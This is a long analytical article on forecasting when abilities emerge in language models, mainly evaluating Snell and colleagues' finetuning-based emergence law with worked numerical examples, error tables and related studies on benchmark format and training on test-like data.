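Suppose an invented task has C = 1.8, k = 0.01 and α = 2. With 7,000 finetuning examples, the natural logarithm of D is 8.85 and its square is 78.4, so the threshold is E = 1.8 + 0.01 × 78.4 ≈ 2.58 nats. With 500 examples the threshold is 2.19 nats, and with the six examples of a few-shot prompt it is 1.83 nats.

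Suppose also that the floor is 2% and that the score rises by 4 percentage points for every 0.1 nats the loss falls below the threshold. Checkpoints with losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0 would then score as follows.

| Examples | Threshold (nats) | Score at loss 2.4 | Score at loss 2.2 | Score at loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2.58 | 9.4% | 17.4% | 25.4% |
| 2,000 | 2.38 | 2.0% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
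| 500 | 2.19 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.01 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 6 (few-shot prompt) | 1.83 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The bottom row is flat, but the rows above it show the threshold moving steadily as the data shrinks.

The model with a loss of 2.0 fails the few-shot test because its loss is 0.17 nats above the threshold. Finetuning on 500 examples moves the threshold to 0.19 nats above the model's loss, and finetuning on 7,000 moves it to 0.58 nats above. Setting E(D) to 2.0 and solving for D shows that the model needs about 88 examples to perform above the floor. If it is the best model available, the forecaster cannot observe the threshold with fewer examples than that, and has to extrapolate from 88 examples down to 6.

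That step is risky because two curves can agree closely on the larger subsets and still predict different few-shot thresholds. A different curve, with α = 1, k ≈ 0.151 and C ≈ 1.25, gives exactly the same thresholds at 7,000 and 500 examples. At 2,000 examples the two curves differ by less than 0.02 nats, which noise could easily hide. The gap is 0.07 nats at 100 examples and 0.31 at 6, since the second curve puts the few-shot threshold at 1.52 instead of 1.83. The forecaster can tell the curves apart only by using the smallest subsets, where the rise is barely visible.

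### Fitting the curve

In practice the forecaster never observes a threshold directly, only the scores of particular checkpoints after particular amounts of finetuning. One could fit a separate hinge for each amount of data and then draw the emergence law through the corners. Snell and colleagues instead put the law inside the hinge and fit everything at once:

Perf = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

This has five unknowns (A, B, k, α and C), and every finetuning run helps to estimate all of them. Estimating them this way requires assuming that A and B are the same for every amount of data, so that finetuning shifts the whole curve sideways without making it steeper or shallower.

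The fit minimizes the squared difference between predicted and actual scores. Each run is weighted in inverse proportion to its number of examples, so the small subsets, which are closest to the few-shot case, count most. In the invented task, a run on 500 examples would count 14 times as much as one on 7,000. Such a fit can reach a poor solution from bad starting values, so Snell and colleagues first tried nearly 3.8 million combinations of starting values on a grid. They then refined the best 100,000 with a standard optimization algorithm and kept the best result.

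The weak models' few-shot scores can also go into the fit, with D set to D₀. These scores are informative even though they are all near chance. In the invented task, a failed few-shot test at a loss of 2.0 is evidence against any curve that puts the few-shot threshold at 2.1.

Including them creates a small complication, because finetuning raises the baseline score as well as moving the point where scores start to climb. A finetuned model can learn trivial facts about the test, such as which answer is most common, before it has any of the skill. Snell and colleagues therefore add an optional offset, Δ, to the predicted score of finetuned models only. The offset made little difference to the accuracy of the forecasts.

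To estimate uncertainty, they drew 100,000 sets of parameters using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that samples parameter values in proportion to how plausible they are given the data. Each set implies a threshold at D₀, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those thresholds. The sampler was very unstable until they adjusted a "temperature", which controls how far the samples may stray from the best fit. Of seven values, they used the highest that kept the samples centred on that fit, so the width of the interval depends partly on a setting they chose. As a check, they refitted the law to 1,000 resampled versions of the data and got broadly similar ranges.

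### Forecasts for four benchmarks

Snell and colleagues fitted the law using only the 3B checkpoints. They located the actual thresholds by fitting a plain hinge to the few-shot scores of all the 3B, 7B and 13B checkpoints. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold.

| Benchmark | Forecast threshold (nats) | Actual threshold (nats) | Error (nats) | Forecast rise came |
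|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | Too early |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | Too early |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | Slightly too early |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | Too late |

A higher loss threshold means earlier emergence, because a model's loss falls as it trains. All four forecasts met the standard, and three were within 0.05 nats. The probability distributions generally peaked near the actual threshold, with a fairly long tail towards later emergence.

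This is a good result for a method that uses models with almost no visible ability. However, Snell and colleagues tested it against known outcomes, by leaving existing larger models out of the fit. The standard of 0.1 nats is also loose, equivalent to about a ninefold difference in training compute in the earlier C4 example.

The GSM8K result needs a further qualification because three of the 3B checkpoints had already crossed the actual threshold of 1.984. Their accuracy was below 3%, about what a model would get by always giving the most common answer, so someone without the larger models would reasonably have assumed they came before the rise. Even so, the forecast was for a threshold that the available models had just reached.

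### How far ahead the forecasts worked

A forecast made just before the rise isn't much use, so Snell and colleagues also measured how much earlier they could have made it. They removed the 3B checkpoints one at a time, starting with the latest, and refitted the law after each removal. For each benchmark, they found the weakest set of checkpoints that still gave a forecast within 0.1 nats. They measured the lead as the training compute of the earliest checkpoint known to be past the threshold, divided by that of the strongest checkpoint in the set.

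On MMLU, the forecast worked with models trained on about 10²² FLOPs, but not with less. The earliest model past the threshold had used about 5 × 10²² FLOPs, which is 4.3 times as much before rounding. The same ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K ratio is based on the earliest successful forecast, although a forecast from somewhat later checkpoints narrowly failed.

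For models trained on the same text, a lead of 4.3 is roughly the step from 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, and 1.9 is a little less than the step from 3 billion to 7 billion. A developer would get a warning about the next model in the range, but probably not about the next generation. The warning would also cover only the start of the rise, when the new model is barely better than chance.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the method as anticipating abilities "up to four times earlier than traditional methods". That wording is misleading, because Snell and colleagues measured the lead against a model that had already crossed the threshold, not against another forecasting technique. The survey also treats fourfold as the range within which the method works, but that was the best result, and the lead was only about half as large on two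 of the four benchmarks.

Snell and colleagues say that their leads fall far short of the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for abilities that had already begun to improve, and that high-stakes uses may need that much warning. Later work suggests that much longer leads are possible for some tasks. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) group the finetuning method with others that gradually make a test easier and then extrapolate back to the original test. Using hints instead of finetuning, they forecast the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs to within 3 percentage points, from models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute.

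### Choosing between two training datasets

Even a short-range forecast could help a developer choose between pretraining datasets for an ability that small models lack. Snell and colleagues tested whether an emergence law fitted to small models could guide that choice, so that the developer wouldn't have to train a large model on each dataset.

Snell and colleagues compared the two versions of OpenLLaMA. OpenLM Research trained V1 on RedPajama, a public collection of text, and V2 on filtered web pages, computer code and parts of RedPajama. OpenLM Research says that V2 is better, but its own benchmark averages differ little between the versions. Both 3B models average 0.53, while the 7B models average 0.55 for V1 and 0.56 for V2.

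Losses on different training texts are not comparable, so Snell and colleagues measured the loss of both versions on the same held-out sample of C4, the collection of web pages used for the loss formula given earlier. They fitted an emergence law for MMLU to the 3B checkpoints of each version, then checked the forecasts against the larger models.

| Version | Forecast threshold on MMLU (C4 loss, nats) | Actual threshold (C4 loss, nats) |
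|---|---|---|
| V1 | 2.254 | 2.226 |
| V2 | 2.311 | 2.318 |

The law correctly ranked V2 first, and both forecasts were within 0.03 nats of the actual values. It predicted a gap of 0.057 nats between the versions, but the actual gap was 0.092. This is only one comparison of two datasets, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of getting the order right.

It is less clear that the order reflects data quality, because V2 also uses a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a tokenizer splits the same passage into fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the passage equally well. The actual V2 threshold is about 4% higher than the V1 threshold, so a tokenizer that needed 4% fewer tokens for C4 could produce the whole gap. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, but Snell and colleagues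 do not mention such a correction.

The comparison also leaves out how much compute each version needs to reach its threshold. Passing MMLU's threshold at a higher C4 loss is an advantage only if the model needs about the same compute or less to reach that loss. Code and encyclopedia articles might improve a model's exam answers while doing less for its predictions of ordinary web pages. A developer choosing between datasets would need to combine the emergence law with a forecast of how C4 loss falls with compute on each.

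### A forecast for LLaMA 2

By 2024, leading models could already do well on MMLU and the other three benchmarks. To try something harder, Snell and colleagues used APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems that range from introductory exercises to competition questions. Half of the problems are for training and half for testing, and each test problem has about 21 test cases on average for checking a program (*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, 2021).

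Snell and colleagues used LLaMA 2, a family of models that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. With two solved problems in the prompt and one attempt at each question, the 7B and 13B models each solved two of the 5,000 APPS test problems (0.04%), and the 70B model solved eight (0.16%). Snell and colleagues suggest that the training text may have contained too little code, but the models did reasonably well on easier programming tests. So they expected that a large enough model trained on the same text would begin to solve APPS problems.

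They finetuned all three models on the full training set and on random fractions of it, down to about 20 problems. Finetuning moved the threshold towards weaker models here too, which is evidence that the effect extends to larger models and harder tasks. The emergence law predicted a few-shot threshold of 1.361 nats, with a 90% interval from 1.324 to 1.386. The 70B model's loss was about 1.5.

To turn this loss into a model size, they fitted a curve to the losses of four LLaMA 2 models, including a 34B version, which they read off a graph that Meta had published:

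L(N) = 1.594 / N^0.089 + 0.408

N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 1.50 nats for 70 billion parameters and 1.36 for 325 billion, so Snell and colleagues forecast that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve APPS problems at about 325 billion parameters. The interval runs from roughly 250 billion to 500 billion. When they instead estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, it widens to 225 billion to 830 billion.

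Neither interval accounts for errors in the second curve, which has three adjustable constants fitted to only four points. Errors in the threshold matter even more. If the forecast were off by 0.1 nats, which would still count as a success on the other benchmarks, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 105 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

The forecast also reaches slightly further than any Snell and colleagues could test. Trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, a 325B model would take about 4.6 times as much compute as the 70B model, while their longest successful forecast reached 4.3 times ahead in compute.

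Nobody can check the forecast, because Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 model of that size. Results from other models don't show whether it is right, because the threshold depends heavily on training data. For example, *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists a score of 61.5% on APPS for GPT-4 with CodeChain, a technique in which the model repeatedly revises its programs, but GPT-4 was trained on different data from LLaMA 2.

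*Magicoder* (2023) reports that Code Llama-Python 7B, a LLaMA 2 model that Meta trained further on large amounts of code, solved 2.3% of a sample of 300 APPS problems without any solved examples in the prompt. That is more than ten times the success rate of the 70B LLaMA 2 model, with a tenth of the parameters. The figure of 325 billion therefore applies only if the developer keeps LLaMA 2's original mix of text, and a developer who wanted a model that could program would have little reason to do so.

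## How reliable the finetuning forecast is

No LLaMA 2 model is large enough to check the APPS forecast, so the main evidence for the finetuning method comes from the four benchmarks where larger models' results were already known. All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold. Snell and colleagues also refitted the emergence law 72 times with parts of the data left out, and they list every result in an appendix. Of these fits, 26 missed by more than 0.1 nats, including 16 that missed by more than 0.5 nats.

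### Leaving out finetuning data

The table gives the error of each forecast in nats. Anything above 0.1 counts as a failure.

| Finetuning data used | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| Without the two smallest subsets | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.634 |
| Without the three smallest subsets | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.988 | 1.513 |
| Without the two largest subsets | 0.005 | 1.017 | 0.057 | 0.004 |
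| First random sample of each size only | 0.006 | 0.244 | 1.557 | 0.179 |
| Second random sample of each size only | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

Without the three smallest subsets, the CommonsenseQA forecast has to extrapolate from roughly 900 examples down to seven, and it misses the actual threshold of 1.83 nats by 0.99. The predicted threshold would therefore be either 2.81 or 0.84 nats. A forecaster could reject 2.81, since models with lower losses still fail the few-shot test, but 0.84 would look like a valid forecast that the ability is very far off.

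On MMLU, by contrast, the forecast improves when the small subsets are left out and fails when the two largest are left out, so a forecaster can't rely on one rule for choosing which finetuning runs to do. The improvement to 0.001 is presumably luck, as is some of the precision in the top row.

The last two rows are the most worrying. With only the first of the two random samples at each subset size, three of the four forecasts fail, but with only the second, all four succeed. Someone who drew only one sample per size could not have known whether their forecasts would fail. Using both samples averages out some of the noise, but a new pair might have given different forecasts.

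A very accurate forecast can come from an unstable fit. The CommonsenseQA forecast has the smallest error in the top row, but it failed in 10 of its 18 reduced fits, more than the forecast for any other benchmark. The GSM8K forecast failed in only two.

The uncertainty estimates didn't give much warning either. In 21 of the 26 failures, at least 95% of the sampled thresholds were also more than 0.1 nats from the truth. For CommonsenseQA without the three smallest subsets, the middle 90% of sampled errors ran from 0.91 to 1.10 nats, so the method was confident in a forecast that was off by about 1 nat.

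The figure of 26 out of 72 is not a fair estimate of the method's failure rate, because the reduced fits overlap heavily and Snell and colleagues designed them to find out how little data the method needs. A forecaster can follow the full recipe, including the extra runs near the smallest subset that still shows a rise, without knowing the answer. Some reduced fits did well with only three checkpoints when these were spread out. Setting D₀ anywhere from one example to just under ten times the number in the prompt made little difference to accuracy.

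### Forecasts from earlier checkpoints

Removing the latest checkpoints is a more practical test because it recreates the position of a forecaster who has only weaker models. The leads of 1.9 to 4.3 times in training compute come from fits made this way.

| Latest checkpoints removed | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
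| 2 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.664 | 0.616 | 2.217 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 2.308 | 0.581 | 1.039 |

The MMLU error of 2.3 nats means little because removing four of the six checkpoints leaves two, and Snell and colleagues say that a hinge needs at least three. The row above is a better guide, with an error of 0.66 nats when three checkpoints are left, compared with less than 0.08 with four or more. Accuracy drops suddenly as the forecaster moves further from the threshold, so the forecaster gets no gradual decline as a warning that the method is near its limit.

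CommonsenseQA fails as soon as the last checkpoint goes. Its lead of 1.9 therefore depends on having the complete set.

On GSM8K, the forecast succeeds with up to two checkpoints removed, fails with three, and succeeds again with four. The reported lead of 3.9 is based on the success with four removed. Snell and colleagues disclose the failure and attribute it to noise, because the error was only just outside the 0.1-nat limit and much of its uncertainty range was inside. That is reasonable, since the limit is arbitrary, but the success with four removed could equally be due to noise. If we count only the unbroken run of successes, the strongest remaining checkpoint had seen 629 billion tokens instead of 210 billion, and the lead falls to about 1.3.

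The last three GSM8K checkpoints were already past the threshold. The same two fits, the narrow failure and the success that followed it, are therefore the only forecasts made strictly from models before the rise.

### Do the intervals contain the actual thresholds?

A forecast can be useful even if its best estimate is somewhat wrong, provided that its stated uncertainty is accurate. Its 90% intervals, for example, should contain the true value about nine times in ten.

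| Benchmark | 90% interval (nats) | Actual threshold (nats) | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.813–2.003 | 1.984 | Yes |
| MMLU | 1.825–1.869 | 1.814 | No |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.781–1.843 | 1.827 | Yes |
| CoLA | 1.712–1.804 | 1.833 | No |

If the intervals were accurate and the four forecasts independent, two or more forecasts would miss about 5% of the time. That is a reason to suspect that the intervals are too narrow, but four cases are too few to show by how much. With two hits in four, the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 7% to 93%. The forecasts are also not independent, because all four use checkpoints from the same 3B training run.

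The actual thresholds are also estimates, taken from a hinge fitted to noisy scores. On MMLU's 1,540 validation questions, chance alone moves a score near the floor by about one percentage point, and the threshold lies only 0.011 nats outside the interval, so noise may explain that miss. The CoLA miss is larger, and the ability appeared in weaker models than almost all of the forecast distribution predicted, which is the kind of error that would matter more for safety.

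Resampling the data instead gives intervals that miss the same two benchmarks. The comparison of OpenLLaMA V1 and V2 adds two MMLU intervals, with loss measured on C4, and both contain the actual value. The V1 interval uses the same models and finetuning runs as the MMLU row above, so changing the loss scale alone made the interval contain the actual value.

In the GSM8K row, the best estimate, 2.006, lies just outside its own 90% interval, whose median is 1.937. The sampler and the fitting procedure evidently gave different values for the most likely threshold, even after Snell and colleagues had tuned the sampler's temperature to bring them together.

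None of these intervals covers variation between pretraining runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that when an ability appears during training depends on the model's random initialization. Larger models acquired abilities more often and earlier, but not on a fixed schedule. If the same holds for OpenLLaMA, retraining the 3B, 7B and 13B models could shift both the forecasts and the thresholds used to check them. The variation may not be large on these benchmarks, because the three models came from separate runs and still fell on roughly the same curve when plotted against loss.

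Van Adrichem and colleagues, who used hints rather than finetuning to make their forecasts, trained several copies of most of their smaller models from different random seeds. Their mean error in forecasting GSM8K accuracy was 3.3 percentage points when they averaged over the copies, and 10.2 points when they used only the original one at each size.

### How much room 0.1 nats allows

The LLaMA 2 losses that Snell and colleagues used for their APPS forecast show roughly how much scale the success criterion of 0.1 nats represents. The loss was 1.75 nats for the 7B model, 1.675 for 13B, 1.575 for 34B and 1.5 for 70B. The step from 13B to 34B is exactly 0.1 nats. Over the whole range, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats takes about 2.5 times as many parameters, and therefore about 2.5 times the compute, since all four models were trained on the same amount of text.

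This example comes from another model family, and the factor varies. The C4 formula gave a factor of nine, partly because the loss there was closer to its lower limit. If a factor of about 2.5 applies to OpenLLaMA, the permitted error is about the size of the claimed leads. It is larger than the leads on CommonsenseQA (1.9) and CoLA (2.3), and smaller than those on GSM8K (3.9) and MMLU (4.3). Since a forecast can be too high or too low, the full range of permitted error spans a factor of about six.

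A much cruder forecast might also have passed. The four actual thresholds run from 1.814 to 1.984 nats, so a guess of 1.90 for every benchmark would have been within 0.1 nats of all of them. That guess uses hindsight, but a forecaster could have chosen a simple rule in advance, such as predicting that the ability will appear 0.05 nats below the lowest loss so far. The final 3B checkpoint had reached the GSM8K threshold but not the one for CoLA, so its loss was between 1.833 and 1.984. If that loss was below 1.964, which is likely, the rule would have passed on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and CoLA.

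Snell and colleagues compare versions of their own formula but do not test it against a rule of this kind. Their forecasts were closer than the fixed guess, with an average error of 0.03 nats against 0.08. They also correctly put GSM8K first by a clear margin, which a single guess for all four benchmarks could not do. For the other three, the predicted order was the reverse of the actual one. Those three thresholds are within 0.02 nats of each other, so their order hardly matters, but for the same reason they give little evidence that the method can distinguish near thresholds from distant ones.

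To check a forecast, Snell and colleagues needed tasks that the 3B model failed and that the 7B and 13B models could do by the end of training. Every threshold therefore had to lie in the narrow range of losses between the small model and the larger ones. No benchmark stayed at chance for all three sizes, so the test could not measure how often the emergence law predicts an imminent rise that doesn't happen. A safety team would want to know that false alarm rate.

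Snell and colleagues also knew the outcomes while developing the method, and they chose the law's logarithmic form by how well it worked on these same four benchmarks. The method passed a partly new test on the second version of OpenLLaMA, with an error of 0.007 nats, but that test used MMLU again.

### What the method needs

The validation covers one family of models and four benchmarks that current systems passed long ago. Snell and colleagues point out that their checkpoints differed only in size and amount of training text. They do not know whether an emergence law would hold for models with a very different architecture, or for models trained by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Such models may have different abilities at the same pretraining loss.

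Some evidence supports this concern. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this ranking with their results on six difficult benchmarks. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models had also gone through different kinds of training after pretraining, which probably weakened the correlation.

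The forecaster also needs training examples. Even the smallest useful subsets often need hundreds, and the larger subsets that help to fit the curve need more. These examples are easy to find for school mathematics. To forecast a dangerous ability, a safety team would have to collect hundreds of successful examples and train models on them, which could produce the ability the team was worried about. For a task that no person or model has yet done, there may be no examples.

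Access and compute also limit the method. Finetuning a model freely requires its parameters, so outside forecasters are mostly confined to open models. By the recipe Snell and colleagues describe, the APPS forecast took 57 finetuning runs, a third of them on the 70B model, not counting any trials to choose settings. It used only three models, the minimum for fitting a hinge. On the four benchmarks, 4 of 12 forecasts failed when the fits kept only three of the last six checkpoints, which is another reason to treat the figure of 325 billion parameters as a rough estimate.

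Snell and colleagues argue that better choices of data could make it possible to forecast further ahead, because they did not design their runs to maximize that distance and some runs were much more informative than others. A forecaster could choose each new run by how much it would improve the fit. Snell and colleagues did not test this.

### Tasks that combine many skills

Snell and colleagues are more doubtful about agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. Finetuning on limited data often fails to improve a model's general abilities, and an agent may need to combine many of them. The researchers found the APPS results encouraging, but a model solves an APPS problem by writing one complete program in a single reply, without having to search through files, run tests or recover from mistakes.

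*Before They Can Solve* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA and two American universities, examines how to choose which pretrained models to develop into coding agents. It explains that many pretrained models fail coding-agent tasks because they cannot reliably write correctly formatted tool commands. Simplifying the task to a single reply removes that obstacle but also removes the need to keep track of changing code, which is the ability of interest.

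Finetuning could have a similar effect. A few hundred examples might teach the model the command format and move the threshold sharply, without showing how soon a larger model would manage the whole task from a prompt. The paper's solution is to use records of successful attempts by fully trained agents. Across ten pairs of models, its three tests' rankings of the pretrained versions closely matched the fully trained versions' results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The tests help a developer choose between existing models, but they do not forecast the scale at which an ability will appear.

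*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, a later paper presented at NeurIPS 2025, extends the emergence law to this kind of task by finetuning LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B for SWE-bench. Success rates rose from 5% to as much as 44%, and the fitted law accounted for 95% of the variation in one model's results and 99% in the other's.

Those percentages measure how well a curve fits models the researchers had already finetuned, not how well it predicts a larger model's performance. A starting score of 5% also suggests that at least one of the models could already do some of the tasks, so it is unclear whether the forecast was made before performance began to rise.

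As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the original OpenLLaMA experiment. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that their hints beat ordinary scaling curves, repeated sampling and a trivial form of hint, but they don't report beating finetuning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports a stricter test on very small models. Its forecasting rule was fixed before the results came in from a training set-up not used to develop it, and all five outcomes fell within the predicted intervals. The rule works only for abilities with a known precursor inside the model, and its signal comes, on average, about 84% of the way through the training time before the ability appears.

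## Why finetuning moves the threshold: evidence from other finetuning studies

There are two main explanations for why finetuning moves the point of emergence towards weaker models. One is that a weak model already has the ability but doesn't show it when prompted, and finetuning reveals it. The other is that the model lacks something that stronger models learn during pretraining, and finetuning teaches it. Snell and colleagues raise this question at the end of their paper and leave it open.

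Similarly, a student might fail a chemistry exam because they don't know chemistry or because they misunderstand the answer sheet. An hour of practice with answer sheets would raise their mark a lot only if they already knew the chemistry.

The two explanations have different implications for a forecast. If finetuning reveals an ability the model already has, the few-shot threshold is the point at which the model can use that ability without help. Another form of help, such as a better prompt or a little test-like text in the pretraining data, could then make the ability appear earlier than forecast.

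If finetuning teaches the ability, the examples substitute for pretraining compute, and the extrapolation works only if there is a regular relationship between the number of examples and the compute they replace. A few hundred examples might also teach a shortcut that has little to do with how larger models learn the task. The threshold would still move, but the shift would be weak evidence about future models.

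### Giving 56 models the same preparation

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), the largest relevant experiment, began by comparing 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models from November 2023 onwards scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

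Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the newer models had seen more text resembling the tests. Some developers had begun to mix questions and answers into the pretraining data, and others had chosen their data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers call this "training on the test task". It differs from leaking the test itself, because the model doesn't have to see any actual test questions.

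To check, the researchers gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the gap between old and new disappeared on both benchmarks. The researchers also created a similar gap by finetuning copies of the older models. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, and further finetuning of both groups removed the difference.

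They then used the older models to study emergence, testing them at intervals during finetuning. They fitted a hinge like the one Snell and colleagues use, but with the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal axis instead of loss. On MMLU, the point of emergence fell from about 10²² FLOPs to about 6 × 10²⁰ after finetuning on 64,000 examples, roughly a 17-fold reduction. This is like moving from the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open research models, to the 410-million-parameter one. The GSM8K threshold also fell as finetuning went on.

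Accuracy also came closer to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. For MMLU, the line explained 63% of the variation in accuracy between models before finetuning (R² = 0.63) and 95% after 64,000 examples. The bend had moved almost out of range, which is a more exact description than Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' claim that emergence gradually disappears. By the usual estimate of compute, only two of the older models, the smallest Pythias, used less than 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so hardly any flat stretch was left to see. The 95% also measures how well the line fits models already tested. Unlike the emergence law, the study did not extrapolate back to a few-shot threshold.

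The starting figure of 10²² FLOPs also needs some caution, because it may reflect the Pythia models' training data as well as their size. All six of the older models below it are Pythias, whose training text probably contained little that resembled an exam. Even the largest Pythia, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, scored no better than chance on MMLU. After finetuning, though, the Pythia models followed nearly the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining had probably included more test-like text, so Pythia's chance-level scores had failed to show most of what the models could do.

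### Why lettered answers matter

The finetuning questions for MMLU could not have taught the models much of what MMLU tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes them as largely reading-comprehension questions, which supply a passage containing the answer. Training on them is a good way to teach a model how to answer multiple-choice questions, but it is unlikely to teach law or medicine.

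Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by changing the format. In the usual version of MMLU, the prompt lists four options labelled A to D and the model replies with a letter. In a cloze version, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. With cloze scoring, MMLU accuracy rose more smoothly with compute, and the newer models lost their advantage. With lettered options, performance still rose sharply between 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs even under the Brier score, in line with Du and colleagues' results on MMLU.

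They also made the opposite change, rewriting HellaSwag and the science test ARC Challenge with lettered options. Evaluators normally run both in cloze form, and neither shows a jump that way. With lettered options, performance on both jumped between 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs, again under both the Brier score and accuracy.

This is strong evidence because the questions stayed the same. To reply with a letter, a model has to judge which option is right and then match that option to its label. Small models are often bad at the matching, and many have a strong bias towards "A". A model that knew the answers to 60% of the questions but always replied "A" would score about 25%. Finetuning on almost any lettered questions could fix the matching, so that the score rises to reflect what the model knows. It fits this explanation that finetuning on the MMLU practice questions also closed the gap between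 old and new models on lettered versions of ARC and HellaSwag.

Cloze scoring measures something slightly different from multiple-choice scoring, because the prompt leaves out the rival options and the model can't compare them. The format may also explain less of the shift that Snell and colleagues found on MMLU, since their finetuning examples came from MMLU and could have taught the model some facts along with the format.

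### How little has to change

In an appendix, Snell and colleagues tried other ways of moving the MMLU threshold. They first varied the prompt, and models began to rise above chance at about the same loss whether it contained five solved examples or none.

They next tried prefix tuning, which places a short sequence of trained vectors in front of the prompt and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. A prefix of eight vectors raised the scores of models already past the threshold but did not move the threshold.

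Low-rank finetuning, usually called LoRA, does change the parameters, but only in a restricted way. A language model stores most of its parameters in large matrices. LoRA adds to a matrix W the product of two much thinner matrices, and at rank 1 these are just a column u and a row vᵀ:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Full finetuning of a 3,000-by-3,000 matrix can adjust 9 million numbers independently, while a rank-1 update has only 6,000, the entries of two vectors u and v. The update always shifts the matrix's output along u, and v determines how far for each input. Snell and colleagues tried ranks 1, 2, 4 and 64, and even rank 1 moved the threshold about as far as full finetuning.

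Such a narrow change seems better suited to revealing knowledge than to teaching 57 subjects, though its capacity alone does not show this. Rank-1 updates to many matrices could probably store the answers to 14,079 four-option questions, which amount to about 28,000 bits. But memorizing those answers would not by itself help with the separate validation questions used for scoring.

The prompt experiments are harder to explain if finetuning only reveals knowledge the model already has. If the model only needed to be told the format, five solved examples should have been enough. A plausible explanation is that matching options to letters is itself a small skill, which weak models lack and can't learn from a prompt. Finetuning would then teach that skill and so reveal the underlying knowledge. The negative results are not conclusive, though, because larger prefixes made training unstable, and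 Snell and colleagues note that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might have had more effect.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined this kind of change more closely, using small artificial models whose abilities they knew in advance. They trained some models on an invented grammar and built others from a short program, such as one that counts how often a given letter occurs in a string. They then finetuned the models on related tasks, such as counting a different letter.

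Finetuning rarely altered the original ability. Instead, the models learned what Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, a small transformation of the ability's output. Removing a few weights or neurons, or retraining briefly on the original data, often restored the original behaviour. This looks much like the small missing skill suggested for MMLU, but the models all began with some relevant ability, so the experiments don't show what finetuning does to a model without any.

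The counting task also shows that a model can appear to have learned a skill when it has only learned a shortcut. The researchers arranged some of the finetuning data so that the new letter's count was always the old letter's count plus a constant. A model could then count the old letter, add the constant, and get every training example right without learning to count the new one, but it would fail on strings without that pattern. Snell and colleagues score their models on questions drawn from much the same source as the finetuning examples, so a model using such a shortcut could still score well.

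### Why mathematics needs a different explanation

The lettering explanation can't apply to GSM8K, because the model has to produce a number. The few-shot prompt contains worked solutions, which show the model how to lay out an answer, but it still has to get several steps right in a row. Finetuning could make that more likely by teaching the model the steps or by helping it use what it has already learned more reliably.

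Wang and Heckel separated these possibilities by training models with almost no new information. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it solutions. The model first trained on a single problem with a known answer. It then trained on the benchmark's questions without their answers, and received a reward whenever its answer matched the most common answer among its own attempts.

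Before this treatment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points below versions of itself that other groups had finetuned for mathematics. After all the models had received the treatment, the gap almost vanished. One correct answer can't teach a model much mathematics, so the base model must already have had most of the ability. However, a version trained on the solutions of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that learning from a strong teacher can add lasting reasoning ability.

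Qwen2.5-Math was a specialized model that could already solve many problems, so this result may not carry over to a model that scores near zero on GSM8K. The second stage of training also requires some competence, because a very weak model's most common answer will usually be wrong.

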